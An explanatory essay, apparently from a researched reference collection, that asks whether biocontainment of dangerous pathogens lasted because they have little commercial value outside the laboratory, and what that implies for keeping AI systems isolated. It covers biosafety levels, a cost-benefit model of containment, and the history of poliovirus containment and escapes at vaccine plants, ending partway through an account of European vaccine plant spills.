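# Did pathogen containment last because dangerous pathogens have no commercial value outside the laboratory?

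## What is biocontainment, and what does the argument about commercial value claim?

Biocontainment is the equipment, buildings and working rules that keep a dangerous organism from reaching people, animals or the environment. Microbiologists have practised it in some form since the middle of the twentieth century. For the most dangerous organisms, such as the Ebola virus, it now means sealed rooms, filtered air and full-body suits with their own air supply. Researchers study the virus in these rooms and take their data out, while the virus stays inside.

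Some early writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expected developers to handle powerful AI systems in a similar way. AI isolation, or boxing, means cutting an AI system off from networks and most people, so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as a text terminal that a few operators read. The companies that later built capable systems connected them to customers and the internet instead.

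One explanation for the difference is commercial. People study pathogens (organisms that cause disease) but do not usually sell them, so containing them costs their owners little. An AI system is worth money because people use it. If this explanation is right, the long history of pathogen containment is a poor reason to expect AI developers to keep valuable systems contained.

### The four biosafety levels

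Laboratories grade their precautions on a scale of four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. Each level keeps the controls of the level below and adds to them. The CDC, the US federal agency for disease control, teaches the scale with an example organism at every step:

- At BSL-1 the microbes do not consistently make healthy adults ill. The example is a harmless strain of *E. coli*. Staff work at an open bench and put on coats, gloves or eye protection as needed.
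- At BSL-2 the microbes are a moderate hazard, like *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that infects wounds. The University of Richmond's *BSL designations*, a short guide to the levels, puts such a laboratory behind self-closing doors and many of its operations inside biological safety cabinets, which are ventilated enclosures that protect the worker and the room. An autoclave sterilises waste with pressurised steam.
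- At BSL-3 the microbes can cause serious or lethal disease when people breathe them in, as *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* does. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, list what the building needs: separation from other laboratories, double-door entry with airlocks, air pressure lower than outside, and high-efficiency (HEPA) filters on the air system.
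- At BSL-4 the example is the Ebola virus. Infections at this level are often fatal, and doctors usually have no vaccine or treatment to offer. Staff either handle the virus inside a gas-tight cabinet or wear a sealed suit that a hose or pack keeps inflated with clean air.

Suits are much more common than cabinets. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found that, of the 49 maximum-containment laboratories for which it had data, 41 used suits, seven used cabinets and one used both.

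Health authorities sort pathogens into four risk groups by how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and whether a treatment exists. Garbuglia and colleagues stress that the risk group does not by itself determine the biosafety level. The laboratory also has to assess the particular procedure. Growing a bird flu virus in large volumes, or in a way that releases fine droplets into the air, is riskier than testing a small sample of it. Some laboratories address that extra risk by adding precautions to BSL-3. They call the result "BSL-3+", a label that no international guidance defines.

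The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* describes containment as a combination of barriers, practices and protective equipment. Each part covers failures that the others cannot. In a BSL-3 room, fans keep the air pressure lower than in the corridor, so a gap under the door lets air in rather than out. A BSL-4 suit is kept at a higher pressure than the room, so if it tears, clean air flows out, away from the wearer's skin. Neither arrangement helps when a vial contains a virus that nobody expects to find in it. In Singapore in 2003, the SARS virus contaminated a sample of West Nile virus in a BSL-3 laboratory and then escaped. Garbuglia and colleagues list poor training, poor record-keeping and problems with the air filters among the faults there.

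So containment depends as much on rules and training as on walls. It depends very little on remoteness, since 46 of the 62 BSL-4 laboratories whose location King's College London could establish are or will be in urban centres.

Besides barriers and rules, biocontainment involves oversight, which means checking that a laboratory does what it is supposed to do. A safety officer does this inside the institution, and outside auditors or inspectors may do it too. Oversight is the most uneven part of the system. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which has been the foundation of American practice since its first edition, is advisory, although its editors acknowledge that some people use it as a regulation. China issued regulations in 2004 that spell out legal responsibility for breaches. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 32 of the 34 African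 countries with a BSL-3 laboratory lack biosafety legislation, regulations or mandatory training. No binding international framework covers BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, and no complete international register of them exists.

Weak oversight gives some support to the commercial argument. If many laboratories contain their pathogens when nobody forces them to, perhaps they give up little by doing so. But the inference is loose, because workers also want to protect themselves from infection, and in a country without an inspectorate nobody records how well laboratories comply.

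### When the scale became standard, and how far it has spread

Microbiologists caught infections at work for decades before anyone classified their laboratories. The earliest accident in the literature dates from 1893, when a researcher injected himself with the tetanus bacterium. In 1949 Sulkin and Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories and identified 1,342 infections caught at work, 39 of them fatal. In 1953 Wedum described classes of safety cabinet, sealed sleeves for centrifuges and the use of gloves and masks. In 1965 Allen and colleagues proposed eight hazard classes for pathogens and three classes of laboratory, and in 1969 Wedum proposed four levels of risk, which the US Public Health Service later confirmed.

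The four-step scale for laboratories became standard in the early 1980s, a little over forty years ago. The World Health Organization (WHO) published the first edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* in 1983, with detailed requirements for BSL-3 and BSL-4, and the American manual followed in 1984.

Counts of maximum-containment (BSL-4) laboratories vary widely. The most recent figure, which Garbuglia and colleagues take from a survey by Muluneh and colleagues, is 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries, along with 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries. King's College London counted 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries at the start of 2023, but only 51 were operating; three were under construction and 15 were planned. The WHO has reported 43. Surveys can easily differ this much because there is no register of these laboratories and no single definition of maximum containment, so the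 difference between 69 and 110 can't be taken as three years of construction.

The number of BSL-4 laboratories has grown, though the exact total is less clear. King's College London counted 59 in 2021 and 69 two years later, using the same inclusive method. Two BSL-4 laboratories operated in the United States before 1990 and three more opened in the following decade, according to *Oversight Without Obstruction*, an article on American high-containment laboratories that draws on a 2007 government audit. After the attacks of September 2001, the country built, began or planned another ten.

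These numbers are decent evidence that the practice lasted. Governments kept paying for sealed rooms through four decades when they could have relaxed the standard, and countries that had none started building them. But the evidence is indirect, because the numbers cover only buildings and would miss a freezer of forgotten vials in an ordinary storeroom.

The same King's College London survey had ownership data for 66 of the 69 BSL-4 laboratories it covered. Governments ran 41 of them as public health institutions, 13 were mainly defence laboratories, 10 belonged to universities and two were privately owned.

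### The argument in premises

With the practice described, the argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People keep a restriction when it costs them little.
2. A dangerous pathogen yields knowledge, and knowledge can leave the laboratory without the organism.
3. An AI system yields its value through use, which means through contact with people, data and other software.
4. So the success of biocontainment, in the sense that it lasted, is only weak evidence that developers would keep AI systems isolated.

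"Cost" in the opening premise means the value lost to isolation, which is what an owner forgoes because the contained thing may not leave. It doesn't include the large expense of running a BSL-4 laboratory, such as the suits, the filters and the years of training. A laboratory can spend heavily on its air system and still forgo almost nothing if nobody had a profitable use for live Ebola virus outside the building.

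The claim about pathogens is that their value is mostly separable, meaning that it can leave the facility while the pathogens stay inside. This looks right for BSL-4 laboratories. King's College London lists their functions as diagnosing suspected infections, studying the properties of pathogens, and developing vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Diagnoses and research results are information, and a new Ebola vaccine can be distributed while the virus stays in the laboratory's freezer. The ownership figures also support the claim, since a public health institute would probably not intend to sell live pathogens.

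BSL-4 is the easy case, though, and it would be wrong to generalise from it to every dangerous organism. Companies grow live pathogens to make vaccines, including at lower levels of containment. The BSL-4 figures don't show whether the commercial value stays separable when pathogens are grown on a production line.

The premise about AI is also a factual claim. It holds that AI companies earn most of their money from people using their systems, and that isolation would stop them earning it. The first could be true without the second, since a developer might conceivably keep a system isolated and sell some of what it produces, much as a laboratory publishes its results. The more this works, the smaller the contrast with pathogens.

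"Weak evidence" in the conclusion has a fairly exact meaning. Suppose that one observer thinks owners keep dangerous things isolated whatever they forgo by it. Another thinks owners do this only while they forgo little. Both of them expect to find the Ebola virus behind sealed doors. Write *E* for the fact that pathogen containment lasted, *H₁* for the view that owners hold firm at any price, and *H₂* for the view that they hold firm only when it is cheap. What should shift an undecided person between the two views is the ratio

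P(*E* | *H₁*) / P(*E* | *H₂*).

If isolating pathogens costs their owners little, both probabilities are high and the ratio is close to one. Learning *E* then barely changes how likely the person thinks each view is. The two views differ sharply on AI, which is expensive to isolate according to the argument itself.

According to the four steps, people keep restrictions that are cheap. It is easy to slide from this into a more ambitious argument, that because isolation is expensive, AI developers would not keep their systems isolated. That conclusion needs the further premise that people tend to drop a restriction when it costs them a lot. The premise may well be true, but the containment of Ebola virus in sealed laboratories cannot establish it. The evidence would have to come from cases where an owner stood to gain by letting a dangerous organism out.

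### The nearest published statements

Two works that compare biosafety with AI come close to this argument, but neither states it in full. David Manheim's essay *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* reaches a similar conclusion from other premises. He describes three differences between the fields. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which medicine increasingly understands, whereas AI could do harm through computer systems, institutions and infrastructure. Pandemic defences are old and well funded, while those against AI are new and mostly theoretical. Biology also has standards for safe work, which AI development lacks. None of these differences concerns commercial value. Manheim comes closest to the argument when he remarks that researchers accept safety protocols because the protocols also protect them. Like the opening premise, this remark explains why a restriction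 is easy to keep, but the reason it gives is self-preservation rather than the absence of a market.

A commenter under the essay objected that one cannot weigh analogies against disanalogies in general, because whether a difference between pathogens and AI matters depends on the inference being made. This seems correct, but the commercial argument largely withstands it, since it uses one difference (what the owner gives up) against one inference (from lasting biocontainment to lasting AI isolation). Someone could accept the whole argument and still think that AI laboratories should copy the way biologists train their staff.

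Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, propose copying of roughly that kind. They consider biosafety procedures, safety officers, training, building design and audits as possible models for how machine-learning researchers release their work. They also warn that the existence of norms in a field does not show that people follow them widely, or that the norms do more good than harm. They come closest to the commercial argument when they describe a "defector problem", in which some researchers agree to hold back a line of work and rivals may gain a competitive edge by ignoring the agreement. But they are discussing whether to pursue or publish research, not whether to connect a finished system to the public, and they do not say that biologists escape the problem because pathogens have no market.

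### Adopted, lasted, worked

People who say that biocontainment succeeded may mean that laboratories adopted it, that they maintained it, or that it stopped organisms from escaping. Each claim has different evidence, and the commercial argument is only about laboratories maintaining it.

Laboratories adopted containment at least partly because their workers had fallen ill and died. The surveys and Wedum's cabinets are part of that history. But a profession can adopt a rule out of fear and drop it once the fear passes, so the reasons for adopting containment do not explain why laboratories kept it for four decades.

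Judged by escapes and infections, containment has a mixed record. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens. Procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3 per cent of the incidents. Garbuglia and colleagues think the true number is higher, because reporting is not mandatory. In 2003 and early 2004 the SARS virus escaped from high-containment laboratories six times, once in Singapore, once in Taiwan and four times from a single laboratory in China. Manheim, however, credits decades of effort with greatly reducing the rate of accidents, though he gives no figure. Testing whether the rate fell would require knowing how many experiments were done, as well as how many incidents occurred.

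Containment lasted only if the owners of dangerous organisms kept applying the restriction year after year, including when they could have pressed for a looser one. A restriction can last even if it sometimes fails. The SARS escapes were failures of containment, but in the years around them governments built more high-containment laboratories and did not abandon containment.

A discovery in 2014 is evidence against the premise that people keep restrictions that cost them little. Boxes of vials dated 1946 to 1964 turned up in an unsecured storage area on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health near Washington, and some held variola, the smallpox virus. Nobody was making money from leaving them there, and moving them to a secure freezer would have cost almost nothing. People can let even a cheap restriction lapse through forgetfulness, so the premise is better read as a tendency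 than as a law. A stronger counterexample would be an organism that its owners kept contained for decades even though they stood to gain a great deal by releasing it.

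## What should happen if lost value decides whether containment lasts?

Suppose two organisms are equally dangerous, but one is worth a great deal outside the laboratory and the other is worth nothing there. If the commercial argument is right, the owner of the valuable organism is more likely to let it out. Testing this means comparing the value lost to isolation with everything else that affects the owner's decision. A simple model has the owner keep containment as long as

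*sH* + *P* > *C* + *L*.

The left side is what the owner would lose by giving up containment, and the right side is what the owner would save or gain. All amounts are in money per year. The owner is whoever makes the decision, which may be a company, a university or a government.

- *H* is the expected harm that containment averts: the chance of an escape multiplied by the damage it would do to everybody.
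- *s* is the share of that harm that the owner would bear, from zero to one.
- *P* is the expected penalty for breaking the containment rule (not a probability, as in the previous section). Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, calculates it, as a first approximation, by multiplying the punishment by the chance of receiving it. A $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction counts as $100.
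- *C* is the running cost of containment, such as filters, training and the output lost because precautions slow people down. It leaves out the cost of the building once the owner has paid for it, which is one reason why keeping containment is easier than starting it.
- *L* is the value lost to isolation, which is what the owner forgoes because the organism may not leave.

The inequality can be tested only if *L* is estimated before anyone looks at what the owner did, because someone who picks the numbers afterwards can make it fit almost any behaviour.

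### Why owners count only part of the harm

The share *s* is usually well below one, because most of the people an escaped pathogen could hurt have no connection with the laboratory. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the example of a polluter who considers the costs and profits of production but not the cost of the neighbours' health care. The polluter's private costs are lower than the costs to society, so the polluter produces too much.

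The economist Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters an amount equal to the harm they do to others. In the inequality, this tax would have the same effect as raising *s* to one. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected could sometimes bargain with the polluter instead. Helbling notes that this requires well-defined property rights, low negotiation costs and no uncertainty about the facts. Bargaining would be impractical for a laboratory, because it would have to negotiate with everyone who might catch its virus.

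Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, apply this reasoning to pathogen laboratories. They describe a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, an infection of livestock, at Pirbright in England. Poorly maintained drainage caused it, but prosecutors couldn't seek damages because they couldn't show that any specific party had been negligent. Governments paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and consumers paid more for food, so on this account *s* was close to zero.

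Even an owner who loses in court may be unable to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. In another example, a utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

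This puts a ceiling on *sH*. If an escape would do damage *h* and the owner has assets *y*, the owner pays at most *y*, so *s* can't be higher than *y*/*h* when the damage exceeds the assets. Doubling the damage then halves *s*, and *sH* stays the same. Past that point, a more dangerous organism gives its owner no stronger financial reason to contain it. (Staff may still have personal reasons, such as fear of infection.)

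Insurance could raise the amount an owner is able to pay in damages, but owners have little reason to buy it. Shavell calculates that if a person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards damages he would never have paid himself. Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose making insurance compulsory for some risky research, or having a state body charge for the risk in advance. They found no functioning market for such insurance, because insurers could not absorb the cost of a global pandemic and the potential market looked too small to justify modelling the risk.

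*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares making people pay for accidents afterwards with regulating their conduct beforehand. Its criteria include whether the responsible party might be unable to pay and whether nobody might sue. Both are serious possibilities after a large outbreak. A regulator can fine a laboratory for a missing filter before anybody falls ill, and the laboratory can probably afford that fine.

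### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Three owners each hold an organism that, without containment, has a 1 per cent chance per year of escaping and doing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage, *H*, is therefore $200 million a year. Each owner has $1 billion in assets and would lose all of it after an escape, so the owner's share of the damage, *s*, is 5 per cent, and the owner's expected loss, *sH*, is $10 million a year. An owner who abandons containment has a 40 per cent chance per year of paying a $30 million fine, so the expected fine, *P*, is $12 million a year.

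One organism is a research stock, another is a virus that a factory grows and kills to make a vaccine, and the last is one that a company wants to sell alive. The amounts are in millions of dollars per year.

| | Research stock | Virus for a killed vaccine | Organism sold alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the owner if free to use it anywhere | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Value lost to isolation, *L* | 1 | 2 | 100 |
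| Running cost, *C* | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| *C* + *L* | 5 | 16 | 104 |
| *sH* | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *sH* + *P* | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Result | Containment holds without a penalty | Containment holds only under penalty | Containment goes |

The vaccine factory has a higher running cost because it grows much more virus. (In reality the larger volume would probably raise *H* too, but the example keeps the hazard equal so that only the costs differ.)

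The company with the live organism has $104 million to gain and only $22 million to lose. It couldn't hide its sales, so it would be more realistic to treat the fine as certain, but even a certain $30 million is far too little. Containment would hold only if the fine exceeded $94 million a year or the company bore more than 52 per cent of the expected harm. If the law forced the company to contain the organism, it might well destroy its stock, which would be worth nothing to it indoors.

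According to the table, this makes the company $82 million better off each year (its $104 million gain less the $22 million it expects to lose) but causes other people $190 million of expected harm. A full accounting would also include the fines the government collects and whatever the customers gain.

### Cutting corners and letting the organism out

Without the penalty, the vaccine factory would be better off abandoning containment too. Most of the gain would come from cutting precautions, which cost $14 million. The factory would have little reason to release live virus on purpose, since that would earn it only $2 million. The inequality combines two ways containment can end. The owner can take less care, which a high *C* encourages, or release the organism, which a high *L* encourages.

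Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, separates the same two decisions for drivers, who choose how fast to drive and whether to drive at all. Under a negligence rule, people pay for an accident only if they took too little care, and courts mostly judge that care rather than how much of the activity people do. Careful people therefore do too much of a risky activity, because they don't pay for the harm they still cause. A law that held a company liable only for careless handling of its organism could fail in the same way, because a careful seller would have no liability for the risk of selling it.

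The penalty for releasing a pathogen has to be higher than the penalty for a lesser violation such as neglecting filters, and higher still when release is more profitable. Stigler points out that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Similarly, if a laboratory paid the same fine for neglecting its filters as for selling live virus, one that had already neglected them would risk nothing further by selling the virus.

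### Why separable value matters more than revenue

The vaccine virus and the live organism in the example are worth the same $100 million a year, but *L* is $2 million for one and $100 million for the other. The difference is in how much of the value is separable, or able to leave the facility without the organism. If the organism is worth *V* to its owner in total, and a share *q* of that value is separable, then

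*L* = (1 − *q*)*V*.

For the vaccine virus *q* is 98 per cent, and for the organism sold alive it is zero.

Polio vaccines can be inactivated or live. A factory makes the inactivated vaccine by growing live virus and then killing it, so the company can sell every dose without any live virus leaving the building. The oral vaccine contains live attenuated (weakened) virus, so a health worker can't give it to a child without releasing the virus.

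The WHO's containment plan for poliovirus preserves some of the virus's commercial value, because vaccine plants can keep using it under containment. According to *Progress Toward Containment of Poliovirus Type 2*, ordinary laboratories are instructed to "destroy, transfer, or contain" their type 2 virus. Governments may designate essential facilities to keep it for vaccine production, research or diagnosis.

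The pressure to release a pathogen is better judged by how much of the money made from it would be lost if it stayed in the laboratory than by whether anyone makes money from it at all. The same applies to an AI developer's revenue.

The total value still matters. If the vaccine virus were worth $10 billion a year, the 2 per cent that isn't separable would be worth $200 million, enough to outweigh everything on the left side of the example.

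### A small lost value is neither necessary nor sufficient

Suppose the research stock belongs to an institution that has $200 million in assets and is in a country without inspectors. Its share of the harm is now 1 per cent, so *sH* is $2 million, and *P* is zero. Containment still costs $4 million a year. The institution would be better off dropping containment even if *L* were zero, so a small *L* is not enough for containment to last.

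Low lost value isn't necessary for containment to last, either. The company with the live organism would keep it inside, despite losing $100 million a year, if the expected penalty were high enough. Prison sentences or the loss of a licence might be enough where a fine could not be, since a company can't pay a fine larger than its assets.

A large *L* makes containment harder to maintain, but the commercial argument alone can't show that containment will fail, because that also depends on *s*, *H*, *P* and *C*. Someone who expects AI developers to reject isolation needs to show that the developers' losses would exceed the harm they would bear plus any penalty they would face, and governments can change the penalty.

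*P* may also depend on *L*. Stigler argues that rational enforcement would make expected penalties rise with the offender's expected gains. If so, laws would be stricter for more valuable organisms. But an industry that stands to gain from release also has more reason to lobby against those laws. The inequality doesn't show which effect is stronger.

### Four predictions

If differences in *L* explain most of the differences in how owners treat dangerous organisms, four things should be true.

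*Agents that are useful only for research should stay strictly contained.* Their value leaves the laboratory as data, so containment loses little of it and *L* is small. If laboratories often relaxed containment of such agents when neither the hazard nor the rules had changed, that would count against this prediction. Finding that they don't would support it only weakly, for the same reason that the containment of Ebola virus does.

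*Production for sale should put pressure on standards, scale and deadlines, but not lead to release.* This applies when the product can be separated from the live pathogen, as a killed vaccine can. Larger volumes and slower work raise *C* while *L* stays small, so manufacturers should push for cheaper precautions and more time to meet new standards. The prediction would fail if manufacturers deliberately released the live pathogen, or if they were no more reluctant to accept strict standards than research laboratories are.

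*Agents that are valuable only when released should be released.* Here *q* is close to zero and *L* is nearly the whole value. Before 2016, immunisation programmes used about two billion doses a year of oral polio vaccine containing all three types of the virus, according to *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines*. But this is an easy test of the prediction, because the vaccine virus is much weaker than the wild one. It would count against the prediction if an owner kept a more dangerous organism of this kind contained for decades without facing a large penalty.

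*An agent should move back into containment when its value outside the laboratory falls.* This is the most useful of the four predictions because it follows one organism over time instead of comparing organisms that differ in many other ways. It would count against the prediction if owners went on handling the agent as loosely as before once its outside value disappeared, or if containment tightened just as much for agents whose outside value hadn't changed. Type 2 poliovirus is a good test case.

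### What happened to type 2 poliovirus

Wild type 2 poliovirus caused its last identified case in 1999, and an international commission certified it as eradicated in 2015. The live vaccine was also causing some polio. Where few people are immune, the weakened virus can spread for long enough to regain the ability to paralyse. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) reports that type 2 accounted for more than 97 per cent of the 686 paralytic cases traced to circulating vaccine-derived virus since 2006. The type 2 part of the vaccine was still causing paralysis after it had lost most of its use.

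In April and May 2016, every country using the oral polio vaccine switched to a version without type 2. *Establishment of a Poliovirus Containment Program and Containment Certification Process* describes the end of routine use as the trigger for strict containment. The requirement to contain or destroy type 2 virus covered both the wild virus and the weakened vaccine strain, which health workers had been giving to hundreds of millions of children.

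Implementation lagged behind policy. By August 2020, 25 countries planned to keep type 2 poliovirus in 73 designated facilities, but Moffett, Llewellyn and colleagues (2020) report in *Progress Toward Poliovirus Containment Implementation* that none of the facilities had yet been certified under the WHO standard. They attribute part of the delay to the COVID-19 pandemic and difficulty qualifying auditors.

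After the commission declared wild type 3 eradicated in 2019, the wild virus became subject to the same containment requirements. The type 3 vaccine strain did not because, according to Moffett and colleagues, there were no immediate plans to stop using it. *L* seems to explain the difference, since the vaccine strain was still needed outside the laboratory and the wild virus wasn't.

Another explanation is *H*, the harm that containment averts. Containing a vaccine strain averts almost no harm while health workers are giving the same strain to children. Once they stop, immunity falls and an escape could start an outbreak. Withdrawing a vaccine therefore both lowers *L* and raises *H*, and each change favours containment. We can't use the type 3 exemption to tell the two explanations apart.

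Smallpox shows that a higher *H* can be enough. The modern vaccine uses a different virus, so the smallpox virus had no comparable outside use to lose. Even so, restrictions on it tightened after natural transmission had stopped, when someone caught smallpox from a laboratory and died. According to *Implementation of Poliovirus Containment in Poliovirus Designated Facilities*, that case reinforced the limits on how many laboratories could hold the virus and the requirements for containing it.

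The history of type 2 after the switch is better evidence for *L*. Outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 continued, and a live type 2 vaccine was again useful for stopping them. The 2017–2018 edition of *Progress Toward Poliovirus Containment Implementation* records the distribution of 126 million doses in 11 countries. The following year's edition projected 312 million doses by the end of 2019, and its authors expected that demand might lead manufacturers to restart production. By then, releasing the live vaccine was riskier than before the switch because fewer children were immune. Moffett and colleagues count 41 type 2 outbreaks since 2016 and think the emergency vaccine probably seeded many of them.

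Health agencies also turned to a new type 2 vaccine made with a more genetically stable virus. The advisory group on poliovirus containment waived the WHO containment standard so that manufacturers could make the vaccine and countries could use it against outbreaks, but still required them to track vials and keep inventories. Vaccination campaigns began using the new vaccine in March 2021, according to *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024*. The waiver is weaker evidence for *L* than the emergency use of the old strain, because the new virus was also less hazardous.

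Health agencies released the old strain even though the hazard of release had risen, which is hard to explain unless its value outside the laboratory had also risen. But that value was protection from paralysis, and public officials made the decision. If this case supports the inequality, it supports a version in which *L* covers anything the decision-maker cares about, and it is weak evidence about whether profit has the same effect.

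## Do vaccine factories hold pathogens as tightly as research laboratories?

Factories that make inactivated polio vaccine are a good test of the prediction that production for sale puts pressure on containment standards but doesn't lead to deliberate release. If the prediction is right, virus should escape through accidents and neglected maintenance, and hardly ever because somebody released it on purpose.

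The record fits that prediction fairly well. No manufacturer of inactivated vaccine is known to have deliberately released its production virus, and the best-documented poliovirus escapes since 2014 were accidents at vaccine plants. It is much harder to tell whether factories are more careless than laboratories, or more resistant to strict standards, because the published counts often combine factories and laboratories.

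### Why a factory is harder to seal than a laboratory

A plant that makes inactivated polio vaccine grows live virus and then kills it. Until the virus is killed, the plant holds far more infectious material than a research laboratory would need. A dropped test tube in a laboratory spills a few millilitres. In July 2018, a tube came loose from a tank at a plant owned by the drug company GSK in Rixensart, Belgium, and about 20 litres of liquid containing live type 2 poliovirus spilled over the equipment and the floor.

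A factory also has more people going in and out than a laboratory, because a production line needs a steady supply of operators, cleaners and contractors. The company has to train each of them and, after an accident, trace them. According to the Risk Assessment Group's *Primary Risk Assessment Polio incident GSK* (2018), written by experts advising the Belgian health authorities, 45 people entered the spill area between the day it reopened and the day a test suggested that virus might still be there. Ten of them didn't work for GSK. Three had come from Britain to do maintenance and had already gone home, and nobody could document whether they were vaccinated.

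Factories also have delivery dates to meet, which may make containment harder. A researcher can usually postpone an experiment, but a factory that stops production may leave health services short of vaccine, as happened with inactivated polio vaccine between 2014 and 2018. In October 2025, at the annual meeting between manufacturers and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the eradication campaign, the director of the WHO's polio programme, Jamal Ahmed, warned that a single failure, including one in containment compliance, could affect the whole supply system. The risk of a shortage gives health officials as well as managers a reason to keep a plant running. None of the polio accident reports discussed below lists a deadline as a cause, so it is only a reasonable guess that schedules affect safety.

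Production also has some safety advantages. Operators repeat the same process, while researchers keep changing theirs, and a company with steady sales can pay for precautions that a university might struggle to afford.

### Eighty years of poliovirus escapes

In *Facility-Associated Release of Polioviruses into Communities*, Bandyopadhyay, Singh and colleagues (2019), from the Gates Foundation, the WHO and CDC, collected reports of poliovirus escaping from laboratories and vaccine plants since 1933. An accident at a Dutch vaccine plant in 2017 prompted the review. To supplement what they already knew, they searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for terms such as "accidental release" and "laboratory accidents", with no date limits, and found 29 references. Such a search can find only incidents that somebody detected and published.

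Their list for the years before polio vaccines has eight entries. Seven are laboratory incidents, in which eight people caught polio and three died. A monkey bit one researcher, another infected person was scratched while moving a monkey, and a doctor caught it during an autopsy. The other entry is a trial vaccine that paralysed 12 people in 1935, six of whom died.

The list for the vaccine era begins with a contaminated vaccine in 1955, which is a separate kind of failure. Nothing follows until 1991. The seven incidents since 1988, when the eradication campaign began, are these:

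| Year | Country | How the authors classify the source | What investigators established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | France | Laboratory and vaccine factory | A woman carried a type 3 strain of the kind used to make vaccine; source unconfirmed |
| 1992 | Netherlands | Vaccine factory | A worker exposed to the virus infected his young son |
| 1993 | Netherlands | Vaccine factory | A child who had been to France carried a vaccine-production strain; source never found |
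| 2000 | India | Laboratory and vaccine factory | Three polio patients had a laboratory reference strain; source never found |
| 2002–2003 | India | Laboratory and vaccine factory | Seven more patients had the same strain; source never found |
| 2014 | Belgium | Vaccine factory | A plant released live virus into the sewers |
| 2017 | Netherlands | Vaccine factory | A spill infected a worker |

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues conclude that most incidents before vaccines happened in research settings and that those of the past three decades "were related to containment failures at vaccine production plants". Their table supports this for only three of the seven recent incidents (1992, 2014 and 2017). They classify three others as laboratory and factory together, and their text says the 1991 strain probably came from a laboratory. The 1993 strain was almost identical to one that French manufacturers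 used, so a factory is a plausible source, but nobody traced the infection.

The apparent shift from laboratories to factories also depends on how people found the infections. Every laboratory infection on the earlier list caused paralysis or lasting weakness. Fewer than one poliovirus infection in a hundred does that, so milder cases almost certainly went unrecorded. Today's workers are vaccinated and usually feel nothing if infected, so a laboratory could have as many infections as it did in the 1940s without anyone falling ill.

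Bandyopadhyay and colleagues credit vaccination, better buildings and better management for the recent lack of laboratory cases, but they admit that the absence of recorded accidents between 1955 and 1991 is hard to explain. They suggest that known incidents may be a small share of the total, because reporting rules used to be loose and few places tested sewage for the virus. Their review is decent evidence that factories sometimes leak, but this possible undercounting makes it poor evidence that laboratories have stopped leaking.

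### The Cutter vaccine: a failure to kill the virus

In 1955 the American company Cutter Laboratories sold about 120,000 doses of polio vaccine in which some of the virus was still alive. According to Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 51 vaccinated children became paralysed and five of them died. The virus also spread from the children to people around them, paralysing another 113 and killing five. No other incident in their review did nearly as much harm.

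The company shipped the virus to its customers in the product rather than leaking it from the building, which is why Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call the incident inherently different from the others and include it only for completeness. The 1935 trial vaccine seems to be the same kind of case.

The Cutter incident shows a weakness in the idea that a vaccine's value can be separated from the pathogen's hazard. An inactivated vaccine leaves the factory without the hazard only if the step that kills the virus works every time. When that step fails, each sale releases the virus, and a high-containment building would make no difference. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues mention a milder and more recent example from India, where about 150,000 vials of oral polio vaccine may have contained the type 2 strain, already withdrawn worldwide.

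Neither case suggests that a manufacturer wanted to release the agent. But anyone who relies on a product being free of a hazard has to check the product as well as the building.

### Spills at European polio vaccine plants

On 2 September 2014 GSK's Rixensart plant released about 45 litres of liquid containing live type 3 poliovirus into the sewers. The company told the authorities that someone had made a mistake during production, according to the Belgian government press release *Communiqué de presse : liquide contaminé rejeté par le site GSK de Rixensart* (news.belgium.be, 2014). The liquid passed through a local sewage works into the river Lasne, whose water eventually reaches the North Sea. BioPharma-Reporter's *Production on hold at GSK vaccine plant after poliovirus enters water supply* (2014) reported that GSK then stopped production. The company said that the sewage works did not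 feed the drinking-water network.

*Risk assessment, risk management and risk-based monitoring following a reported accidental release* (Duizer, 2016) puts the amount of poliovirus released at ten trillion (10¹³) infectious particles. Laboratories found no poliovirus in samples from the sewage works, rivers, mussels or Dutch sewage. *Laboratory analysis of environmental samples taken following the reported release* (Duizer, 2015) found no spread in two Dutch communities where many people were unvaccinated.

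The release put people at risk even though no virus was detected. In Duizer's model, someone swimming in the affected Belgian waters had a more than 50 per cent chance of infection for several days, and the risk from shellfish was high enough to justify advising people to cook them. Investigators did not have data on water flows when they needed them, and earlier estimates had assumed too much dilution. Duizer argues that every vaccine plant should have calculated this risk before growing wild poliovirus on a large scale. The calculation would have cost very little compared with the plant itself, so expense doesn't explain why it was missing.

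Four more accidents followed in 2017 and 2018, all within twenty months. All four began when a pipe or tube came loose from equipment full of live virus.

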